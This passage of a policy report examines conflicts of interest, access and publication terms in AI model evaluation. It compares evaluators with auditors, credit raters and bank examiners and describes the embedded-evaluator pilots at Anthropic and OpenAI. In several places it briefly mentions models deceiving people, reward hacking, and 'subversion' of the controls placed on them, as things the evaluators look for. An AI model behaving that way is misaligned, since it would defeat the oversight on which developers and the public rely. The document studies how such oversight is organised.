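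Bias is easier to study in credit ratings than in AI evaluations, because there are thousands of rated bonds and borrowers eventually either repay or default. An AI evaluator might report on only a handful of models a year, and no comparable outcome shows whether it was right.

Bonsall's argument about information probably applies well to AI evaluation. Developers may show more to an evaluator they hired and trust than to one someone else sent. A reform that removed the developer's choice of evaluator without guaranteeing access could make the findings less biased but also less informed.

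### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 amid an accounting fraud scandal. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's largest accounting firms and went out of business after the scandal.

Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. They say the consulting left Andersen auditing work it had helped to design, and that incentives within the firm favoured keeping the client happy.

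The case is hard to reconcile with the belief that a valuable reputation guarantees honest work, since Andersen's *L* in the formula was the whole firm. One explanation is that the decision-makers thought exposure was unlikely. Another is that a firm's interests differ from those of its staff. A partner whose career depends on one big client may lose a great deal if the client leaves, while the harm from a scandal falls on thousands of colleagues who had nothing to do with it.

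Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which left companies to pay their own auditors but restricted the other services that auditors can sell to clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects those firms' work and can fine them. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

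More than a decade later, Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* judged that the rules on auditor independence seemed to be working so far. Brundage and colleagues are less satisfied, noting that the oversight board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for lax attention to detail and box-checking. They also cite the later scandal at Wirecard, a German payments company, as an example of how pressure to keep large clients can distort an auditor's judgement.

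Andersen is a single case, and nobody can know how it would have audited without the consulting fees. But the case illustrates a risk for large professional firms that enter AI evaluation, because many also advise companies on building and using AI. A firm that helped a developer design its safeguards should not certify that they work.

### The case for letting developers pay

Defenders of letting developers pay their evaluators can point out that most auditing works this way. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hires the auditor directly. Much of that auditing is useful, and the defence depends on reputation, liability and professional standards keeping it useful.

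Evaluators depend on their credibility, because developers have little reason to buy reports that readers don't believe. In a companion paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence for this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also expect reputation to encourage accuracy more when a market has only a few auditors, because each has more to lose. AI evaluation is such a market, and an organisation such as METR would be badly damaged if it were caught hiding a dangerous result.

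But an evaluator has a reputation with developers as well as with the public, and the two groups may reward opposite behaviour. There are only a few frontier developers, so losing one as a client or a source of access hurts an evaluator far more than losing one factory hurt a Gujarati auditor. Duflo and colleagues caution that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not kept quality reliably high without regulatory oversight.

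Reputation also depends on whether an evaluator's mistakes are discovered. Outside researchers can test a model after its release and may find something the evaluator missed, but one miss proves little because no test finds everything. A pattern of misses would be more convincing, but it would take years to build up. Tests of models that a developer uses only internally are even harder to check.

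Liability has a similar weakness, because even a heavy penalty deters little when detection is unlikely. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certification for filing false reports, but they filed them anyway, presumably because they did not expect anyone to check. In AI, too much liability may also lead evaluators who fear lawsuits to avoid the work altogether. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established best practices.

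Professional standards have somewhat better support. According to Brundage and colleagues, research on financial auditing has found that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings, and publishing the terms of an audit may also help. Evaluators could adopt both measures quickly and without a new source of funding.

Other professions commonly limit how much of a firm's annual fees may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be difficult to apply to AI. If an evaluator worked only for six frontier developers and earned the same from each, each would supply about 17% of its income, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or evaluators with other kinds of clients. A higher threshold would be easier to meet but would allow more of the financial dependence that the limit is meant to prevent.

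## How do the embedded evaluations of late 2026 divide payment, access and publication?

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began placing outside evaluators inside their companies. At least two of these evaluators take no fee, but in every case the developer chose the evaluator, decides what it can see and has some control over what it can publish. The terms seem to depend more on the developer than on who pays. METR takes no payment from either company, yet it has much broader access at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

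### How the pilots began

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, as CNBC reported. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) dates Altman's own pledge to 12 September and describes it as a promise of employee-level access. The pledges left open who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to.

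Publication was the hardest point to settle. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted outside assessors to follow seven principles, including allowing time to fix problems before publishing them. A delay makes sense if a finding would help attackers exploit a fault, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that a developer has argued badly for its model's safety, because nobody can exploit that.

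In mid-October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to a follow-up story carried by NDTV, the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and evidence of risk. For example, a new training method might interest a company's rivals and also explain why its models have started to deceive people.

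On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work inside the company. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in its discussions. OpenAI announced its own pilots a month later.

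The table below gives the main terms. A dash means that the term is unclear.

| Evaluator | Payment and in-kind support | Staff and duration | Access | Publication | Staff approval and disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No fee; laptops, office space, internal tools | Six people | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | METR can dispute redactions in public |
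| SecureBio at Anthropic | – | – | Narrow review of one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | – |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | – | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's | – |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Fee unclear; computing and tools | Six people for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports, which OpenAI can ask to redact | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
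| METR at OpenAI | No fee | – | One large training run at first | OpenAI can redact | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; computing, devices, workspace | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI approves staff; disputes can go to a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Fee unclear | – | Models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public | – |

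### Anthropic's three tiers of access

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. It wants evaluators to see this information and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Readers would therefore rely on the evaluators' judgment of unpublished material.

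Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. According to NDTV, evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and close to the same access as an employee.

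METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned AI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

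Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can redact a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. CNA says Anthropic can remove this information from a report, while NDTV says METR cannot see it at all. The difference matters because METR can still take the information into account in its conclusions if Anthropic only removes it from the report.

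SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic is also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic pays the third evaluator, Faculty, which is Accenture's specialist AI business. Faculty's work is due to include model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic said in a blog post quoted by CNBC that it was paying because the work was important and urgent and there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

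Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough that one contract is unlikely to make it financially dependent on Anthropic, though Faculty's managers may care a great deal about keeping the work. METR easily meets the financial part of this standard. Any embedded evaluator finds the operational part harder to meet, because it works in the developer's offices and on the developer's machines.

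### The first report after the announcement

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. It assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

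For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the few categories reported in October. METR may have done the assessment under separate terms, or the October categories may have been broader than they sounded. Either way, the lack of a veto did not ensure that readers could see METR's reasons for its conclusions.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell roughly how much is missing, which METR's early non-disclosure agreements did not guarantee.

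However, METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Outside experts could add the most by examining ambiguous evidence like this themselves.

Financial auditors also ask readers to trust conclusions drawn from papers the public never sees, but the board that oversees American auditors can inspect their work. No public body appears to have a similar right to check the published conclusions against METR's unredacted evidence.

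### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised the four assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

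At least two of the four embedded evaluations are unpaid. Transluce, a nonprofit, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff are accepting payment from OpenAI for the pilot. METR's policy, repeated in its *Featured Research*, is to accept no compensation for its evaluations.

It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo or Goodfire. Apollo generally charges a market price for its work, so a fee would be consistent with its rules. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, but his impression of the assignment is not evidence of a fee.

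Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, reviewing the company's internal tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected evaluations, many transcripts and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

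OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction removes much of what embedding could add to public knowledge, because outsiders can already test released models to some extent but have no other way to learn about internal ones.

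The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to this committee, bypassing the managers whose work it is reviewing, but people within OpenAI's governance structure still make the final decision.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which a team of six will spend four months looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that keep it or its successors under control. Apollo will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

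OpenAI can limit what Apollo sees when access is technically infeasible, poses security risks or threatens intellectual property, but not simply because the information is unflattering. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, access also covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Apollo plans two public reports and can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

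METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR would set its own priorities and decide what to look for. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models.

Goodfire will study models while OpenAI trains them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, but it will publish some of them. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this work is closer to supplementation than to confirmation. Mowshowitz also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A possible sale would give an evaluator a much stronger financial reason to please a developer than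 an ordinary fee would.

### How unpaid evaluators still depend on the developer

METR's funding is the same in both of its pilots, but its access differs. At Anthropic it has access close to an employee's, while at OpenAI it starts with a single training run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. More donations would not have secured the proposed access, because only OpenAI can grant it.

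Some evaluators may also get better access later. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after SecureBio's current review of an Anthropic report. SecureBio therefore knows that Anthropic will have read the review when it decides. Similarly, Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. There is no evidence that either evaluator has softened its findings, but both could lose these opportunities if the companies dislike what they report.

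METR's history with Anthropic is a reassuring counterexample. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported (METR, 2026). METR criticized, among other things, Anthropic's reliance on a survey, which it considered weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR better access than any other evaluator received.

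METR's critical review evidently did not end its relationship with Anthropic. But Anthropic had just made a public pledge, and METR was the best-known evaluator available, so turning METR away would have been embarrassing. A less prominent evaluator might not be able to criticise a developer as safely.

A developer could weaken this incentive by setting the terms of the next assessment before it sees the results of the current one. For example, Anthropic could publish the conditions for moving up a tier, such as security checks and relevant expertise, and promise to ignore how favourable an evaluator's earlier findings were.

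### Talking to employees

Employees can tell evaluators about problems that do not appear in the documents. OpenAI's pilots restrict conversations with employees more than Anthropic's arrangement with METR does. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

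In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo also said it cannot publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model. If OpenAI will not confirm this and Apollo finds no other proof, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how that limits its conclusions.

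OpenAI has a legitimate reason to want some check of this kind, because an employee can be mistaken or know only part of the story. But an evaluator could deal with that by seeking a second source and giving the company a chance to respond, as a journalist would. The attestation rule gives OpenAI more control, because it lets the company keep an employee's account out of the report without showing that the account is wrong.

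Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and request official statements about things they have learned informally.

The restrictions look more worrying because in October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. The company told CNBC that they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

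OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. The public evidence does not show who is right, and both accounts could be partly true, since sharing information with an evaluator might break a company's rules on handling it. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. If so, the dismissals could make employees less candid with evaluators even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

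By encouraging employees to share information with METR, Anthropic tells them that doing so is part of their job. OpenAI could give its employees similar protection by publishing a list of what they may tell an assessor without asking first.

### Narrow scope and small teams

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly compared it with Altman's promise. Korbak called the September pledge an overpromise that the company now wanted to "quietly walk back". Mowshowitz was more generous, saying that people should welcome valuable work by credible evaluators that nobody forced OpenAI to allow. But he agreed that the programme fell short of employee-level access, and noted that OpenAI's announcement linked the pilots to the White House document without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

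OpenAI's main defence is that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A company might reasonably start small, particularly since stolen model files could be used to do serious harm. The fuller assessment planned with Transluce for early 2027 will give some indication of whether OpenAI intends to go further.

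The narrow scope may already be affecting the work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. The article cites researchers at Nightingale, Von Arx's group, so it adds detail to her criticism but is not an independent second opinion. Readers may take "we found no subversion" to mean that there was none, when Apollo may have lacked the access needed to find it.

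Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. Some variation is reasonable, because a team that studies a training run needs different files from one that reviews test results. Differences that concern independence, such as the right to publish or to choose staff, are a problem because readers must study each agreement before they can compare the reports. Transluce will help by documenting its working conditions under the AEF-1 standard.

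The small size of the teams is a weakness at both companies. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He argued that evaluators with employee-level access also get as many documents as employees do, so a small team would spend most of its time keeping up and would inevitably leave some things unreviewed. He still thought the arrangement was better than nothing, and said the test was whether Anthropic would add evaluators as its models became more capable.

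The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports Krell's concern. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI at first gave the three investigators only two days on site, and later invited them back twice. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

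AI tools will probably improve, and embedded teams will have months instead of days. But an evaluator that uses AI to read a developer's files may be relying on that developer's own models, which would be a problem if it suspects those models of deception. Using a rival company's model would avoid this, but the developer might not want to give a rival's software access to its secrets.

### The comparison with bank examiners

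Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking oversight, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The daily work is similar in that outsiders have desks inside the organisation, read internal documents and talk to staff over a long period, so they can learn things a short visit would miss.

METR has far less legal power than a bank examiner. In the United States, federal law entitles examiners to inspect a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR has only the access that Anthropic agreed to give it. If it finds something dangerous, it can warn Anthropic and publish a report, but it cannot make the company change anything. Anthropic also chose METR, while a bank cannot pick its own examiners.

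US national banks pay compulsory fees for their supervision. Their examiners can still be reasonably independent because a bank cannot withhold the fee or replace an examiner it dislikes. METR, by contrast, takes no money from Anthropic but works there with Anthropic's permission.

METR can publish its conclusions and say when Anthropic has removed the evidence for them. This gives it an advantage over American bank examiners, whose reports are confidential and usually unavailable to depositors. The ability to publish partly makes up for METR's lack of legal power, because public criticism is the main pressure it can apply.

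Krell thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and a process developed over decades. Rotation helps because people who work beside the same colleagues for years may start to share their assumptions. METR's staff could do the same, but METR is small and cannot easily replace the six with people who know Anthropic's systems equally well.

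## Which testing should public bodies do themselves, and which should they buy or fund?

Public bodies are best placed to run tests that need classified knowledge or deep access to a dangerous model, and they can pay others to do much of the rest. Oxford researchers and their co-authors reach roughly this conclusion in two frameworks. But this division works only if governments have testing institutes with enough money, staff and access to do their share. The British institute has far more money and staff than the American one. Unlike the EU's AI Office, neither can compel a developer to cooperate.

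### What a state can add

A publicly funded institute does not need a developer's fees, so it loses no income by publishing unfavorable results. Governments also hold secret information about weapons, employ people with the clearance to read it, and can pass laws that force a company to open its files. Private evaluators usually have none of these advantages.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued in November 2026 that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is only partly right about clearances, because some people in private industry can get them, according to *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from January 2025. The memo adds that companies would struggle to do large-scale work with classified material and could not use the most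 sensitive material at all. It also warns against overestimating the need for clearances. Testers can learn a lot about biological risk without using secret information, by checking how well a model troubleshoots a laboratory method.

Legal power may be the state's most valuable advantage, because it would let an evaluator get access without relying on the developer's goodwill. A public institute without that power depends on developers for access, just as METR does.

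### What the British, American and European bodies do now

Britain's AISI tests frontier models before and after release. It has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI, and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which would make AISI's a little under $90 million.

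AISI has no regulatory powers, but it is well connected in government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer points out that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may mean that AISI finds more, but developers write the system cards and may leave out some of what an institute told them.

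CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, giving CAISI access to their new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements later.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ quotes the lawmakers' instructions as "up to" $10 million for CAISI, but "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement.

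The rest of CAISI's $15 million comes from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. Since May 2025 the fund has prioritized full repayment, although it may accept less for urgent projects, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. Repaying the loan in full would take a whole year of CAISI's appropriation.

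An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to draw up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The 30-day maximum is about 21 working days, just over the 20 that an independent evaluation often needs, according to the AEF-1 standard. Under the order, the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

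The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows it to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents do not show whether the model complies with the law, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. The European Commission, of which the Office is part, can fine a developer that refuses access. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, so they have a short record.

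Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want the United States to have a similar power. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. But if the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed NSA would let models through before finishing its reviews.

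### Lessons from nine other industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, eight American and one European, in fields from aircraft safety to company accounts. It found that public bodies do more of the auditing when an audit is more critical and when a few firms dominate the industry.

By one definition, an audit is critical when four things are high: the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty about the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information an auditor must see. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation score highly, and public bodies do much of the auditing in both. For radio devices, which pose less danger, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the government checks the auditors.

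Market concentration matters because a public body can inspect six companies more easily than six thousand. Stein and colleagues measure it with the Herfindahl index, which squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds the results. For AI they assume two firms with 25% each and four with 12.5% each:

2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,250 + 625 = 1,875

The index is 1,500 for American nuclear power and 211 for the wider electricity industry. The figure for frontier AI depends on assumed market shares, but it is clearly closer to the figure for nuclear power.

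From these cases, Stein and colleagues derive three steps for assigning an audit:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. An auditor chosen by the developer is acceptable only when people understand the risks well and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private firms can take on large volumes of work that does not involve sensitive information.
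3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers. Independence matters most for critical work, and efficiency for the rest.

Governments can apply the steps separately to developing a test, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. A private laboratory could therefore run a test while a public body decides what the result means.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing AI models for critical risks when the tests need sensitive information and access to at least some of the model's inner workings. They would leave most audits of a company's management and security to private auditors under public oversight, along with "black-box" tests, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

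The recommendation depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Stein and colleagues score each industry's characteristics from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and average the scores. Nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI could score from 1.7, slightly above financial ratings, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who thinks the risks are modest could use the same method to justify leaving most of the work to private firms.

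The case studies also describe who does the auditing but not how well they do it. Stein and colleagues assume that a system works better when the auditor's strengths suit the industry's conditions. That is plausible, but nine cases cannot establish it, and politics or historical accident may explain some of the arrangements.

Their staffing estimates are also rough, but they suggest that current institutes are too small. They estimate that if AI remains highly critical and concentrated, a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of people for auditing, with up to a dozen collecting evidence on a single threat. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, CAISI's $15 million would pay for 60 people and $100 million would pay for 400, with nothing left for computing in either case.

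### Who should write the test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, which Stein also co-wrote, is narrower in scope, covering the development of tests. This includes deciding what danger to look for, writing the questions and working out how to draw out a model's abilities. The people who develop a test don't have to be the ones who run it.

The memo compares four ways to develop tests. A government institute that develops a test itself can protect secrets and stay independent, but the work is expensive and does little to help other evaluators grow. Working with contractors brings in specialists and still allows the use of classified information, though it requires more coordination. Grants to third parties encourage experiments and let several teams attempt the same problem, but the funder has less control over quality. AI companies have the most expertise and can develop tests cheaply,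 but they benefit from tests that make their models look safe.

To choose among these routes, the memo's abstract counts nine criteria, though the main text numbers eight. Four concern the risk:

- the subject expertise that the test requires
- the sensitivity of the information, and any clearances needed
- the urgency of having a test
- how strongly the people developing it want to prevent the harm

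The other four concern the method:

- the level of access to the model
- the cost of development
- the technical expertise required
- how easily a government could verify that the test works

The memo applies its criteria in two stages. It first rules out anyone who lacks the necessary expertise, clearance, access or money. It then compares the rest on speed, efficiency and whether they are independent enough given the danger. If a capable developer has a conflict of interest, the decision depends on whether, and how soon, a public body would notice a faulty test. A company might reasonably write a test that others can easily check, but not one that only its own staff understand.

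### A test of biological weapons knowledge

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen using public information. It could commission a human uplift study, in which one group works with the model, another works without it, and researchers compare the results. If 40% of the people with the model complete a task and 25% of those without it do, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

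*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* discusses this example. The study requires biologists but no classified information, and usually no special access to the model, so several kinds of organisation could design it. Because the possible harm is large and the routes to it are uncertain, the memo suggests that public bodies fund several third parties to develop such studies, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

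Under Stein and colleagues' three steps, this audit would probably be critical because the harm is severe and uncertain, even though the information is public. That would rule out a tester chosen by the developer. The second step favours outside specialists, since few people know how to design biosecurity tests and many of them work outside government. The government could sensibly appoint a group such as SecureBio to run the study and have its own experts judge the findings.

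The two results are compatible, because a company could help to write the test without choosing who runs it. The frameworks differ more on the resources needed. The memo expects an uplift study to be fairly cheap because it involves no long technical process. Stein and colleagues describe tests of this general kind as unstandardised and demanding in time and expertise. The resources needed probably depend on the tasks. A written exercise might take volunteers an afternoon, while laboratory work could take weeks and need its own safety measures.

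Now suppose the government wants to know whether the model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon, and the testers need almost complete access to the model to draw them out. Writing the test may require classified information about real weapons, and the model's answers could be dangerous. Both frameworks would give this work to a public body, which could bring in specialists with security clearance. Even a very good private evaluator would struggle to compete, because it could not check the model's answers against the classified information.

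### How a state can pay without testing

A government that pays someone else to do testing can keep a lot of control over the work or very little. The table shows how much it usually keeps under five arrangements, though individual terms vary.

| Arrangement | Control over methods | Control over results |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work with a contractor | Shared by the institute and the contractor | Mostly the institute |
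| Contract awarded by tender | The government sets the task and bidders propose how to do it | Mostly the government |
| Grant | Mostly the recipient | Mostly the recipient |
| Authorised private tester, as with Scale AI | Shared by the institute and the tester | The developer decides whether to share them with the government |
| Shared computing | The user | The user |

In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers, as the first third-party evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two would design tests together, possibly in mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale would run them for any developer that volunteered. A developer could test its model once and then choose whether to share the results with government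 institutes in several countries.

Scale AI argued that the arrangement would spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities, which it thought were unlikely to meet demand. The arrangement could also have helped smaller developers, since the institute's testing agreements until then had been with large companies. But it gave the government little control over which results it saw. A developer could withhold a bad score from the institute, so the scores that officials saw might have been better than average.

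It is unclear whether any developer used the scheme. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute and changed its mission. The same month, Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. A rival developer would have had good reason to hesitate before giving Scale an unreleased model. A government that relies on one private tester should therefore reserve the right to end the arrangement if a developer buys a stake in the tester.

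Contracts give a government more say. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, with separate lots for subjects such as biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. METR has a contract with the AI Office for this kind of support. The contractor answers to the Office instead of the developer, and the developer does not choose the contractor.

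Grants suit research when nobody yet knows the best method. In 2024 AISI opened a grant scheme for research on AI's risks to society, offering up to £200,000 per project. The recipient normally decides how to do the work and can publish whatever it finds. This protects the research from political interference, but a government that needs an answer about a particular model within days should not rely on a grant.

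Shared computing lets researchers run tests but leaves almost everything else to them. A bill that two members of Congress drafted in June 2026 would create a testbed where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together. It would also give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, which provides researchers with data, training and computing, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Computing is most useful for testing models that anyone can download. It does not give researchers access to models that developers keep private, although Stein and colleagues suggest developing methods on open models and applying them to closed ones later.

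Governments can also help without paying for a particular test. AISI publishes Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations, which lets it influence other people's methods at little cost. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* suggests that institutes negotiate access to models on behalf of private evaluators. This could help a small evaluator more than a grant would, because a developer might more readily refuse a nonprofit than a government.

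A government needs enough expertise of its own to recognise poor work, whichever arrangement it uses. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in industries such as aviation and health care learned through continued access to information, which later allowed them to write standard guidelines and hand some of the auditing to private firms. An institute that bought all its testing from the start might never learn enough to judge the quality of that testing.

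### Pay, politics and economic interests

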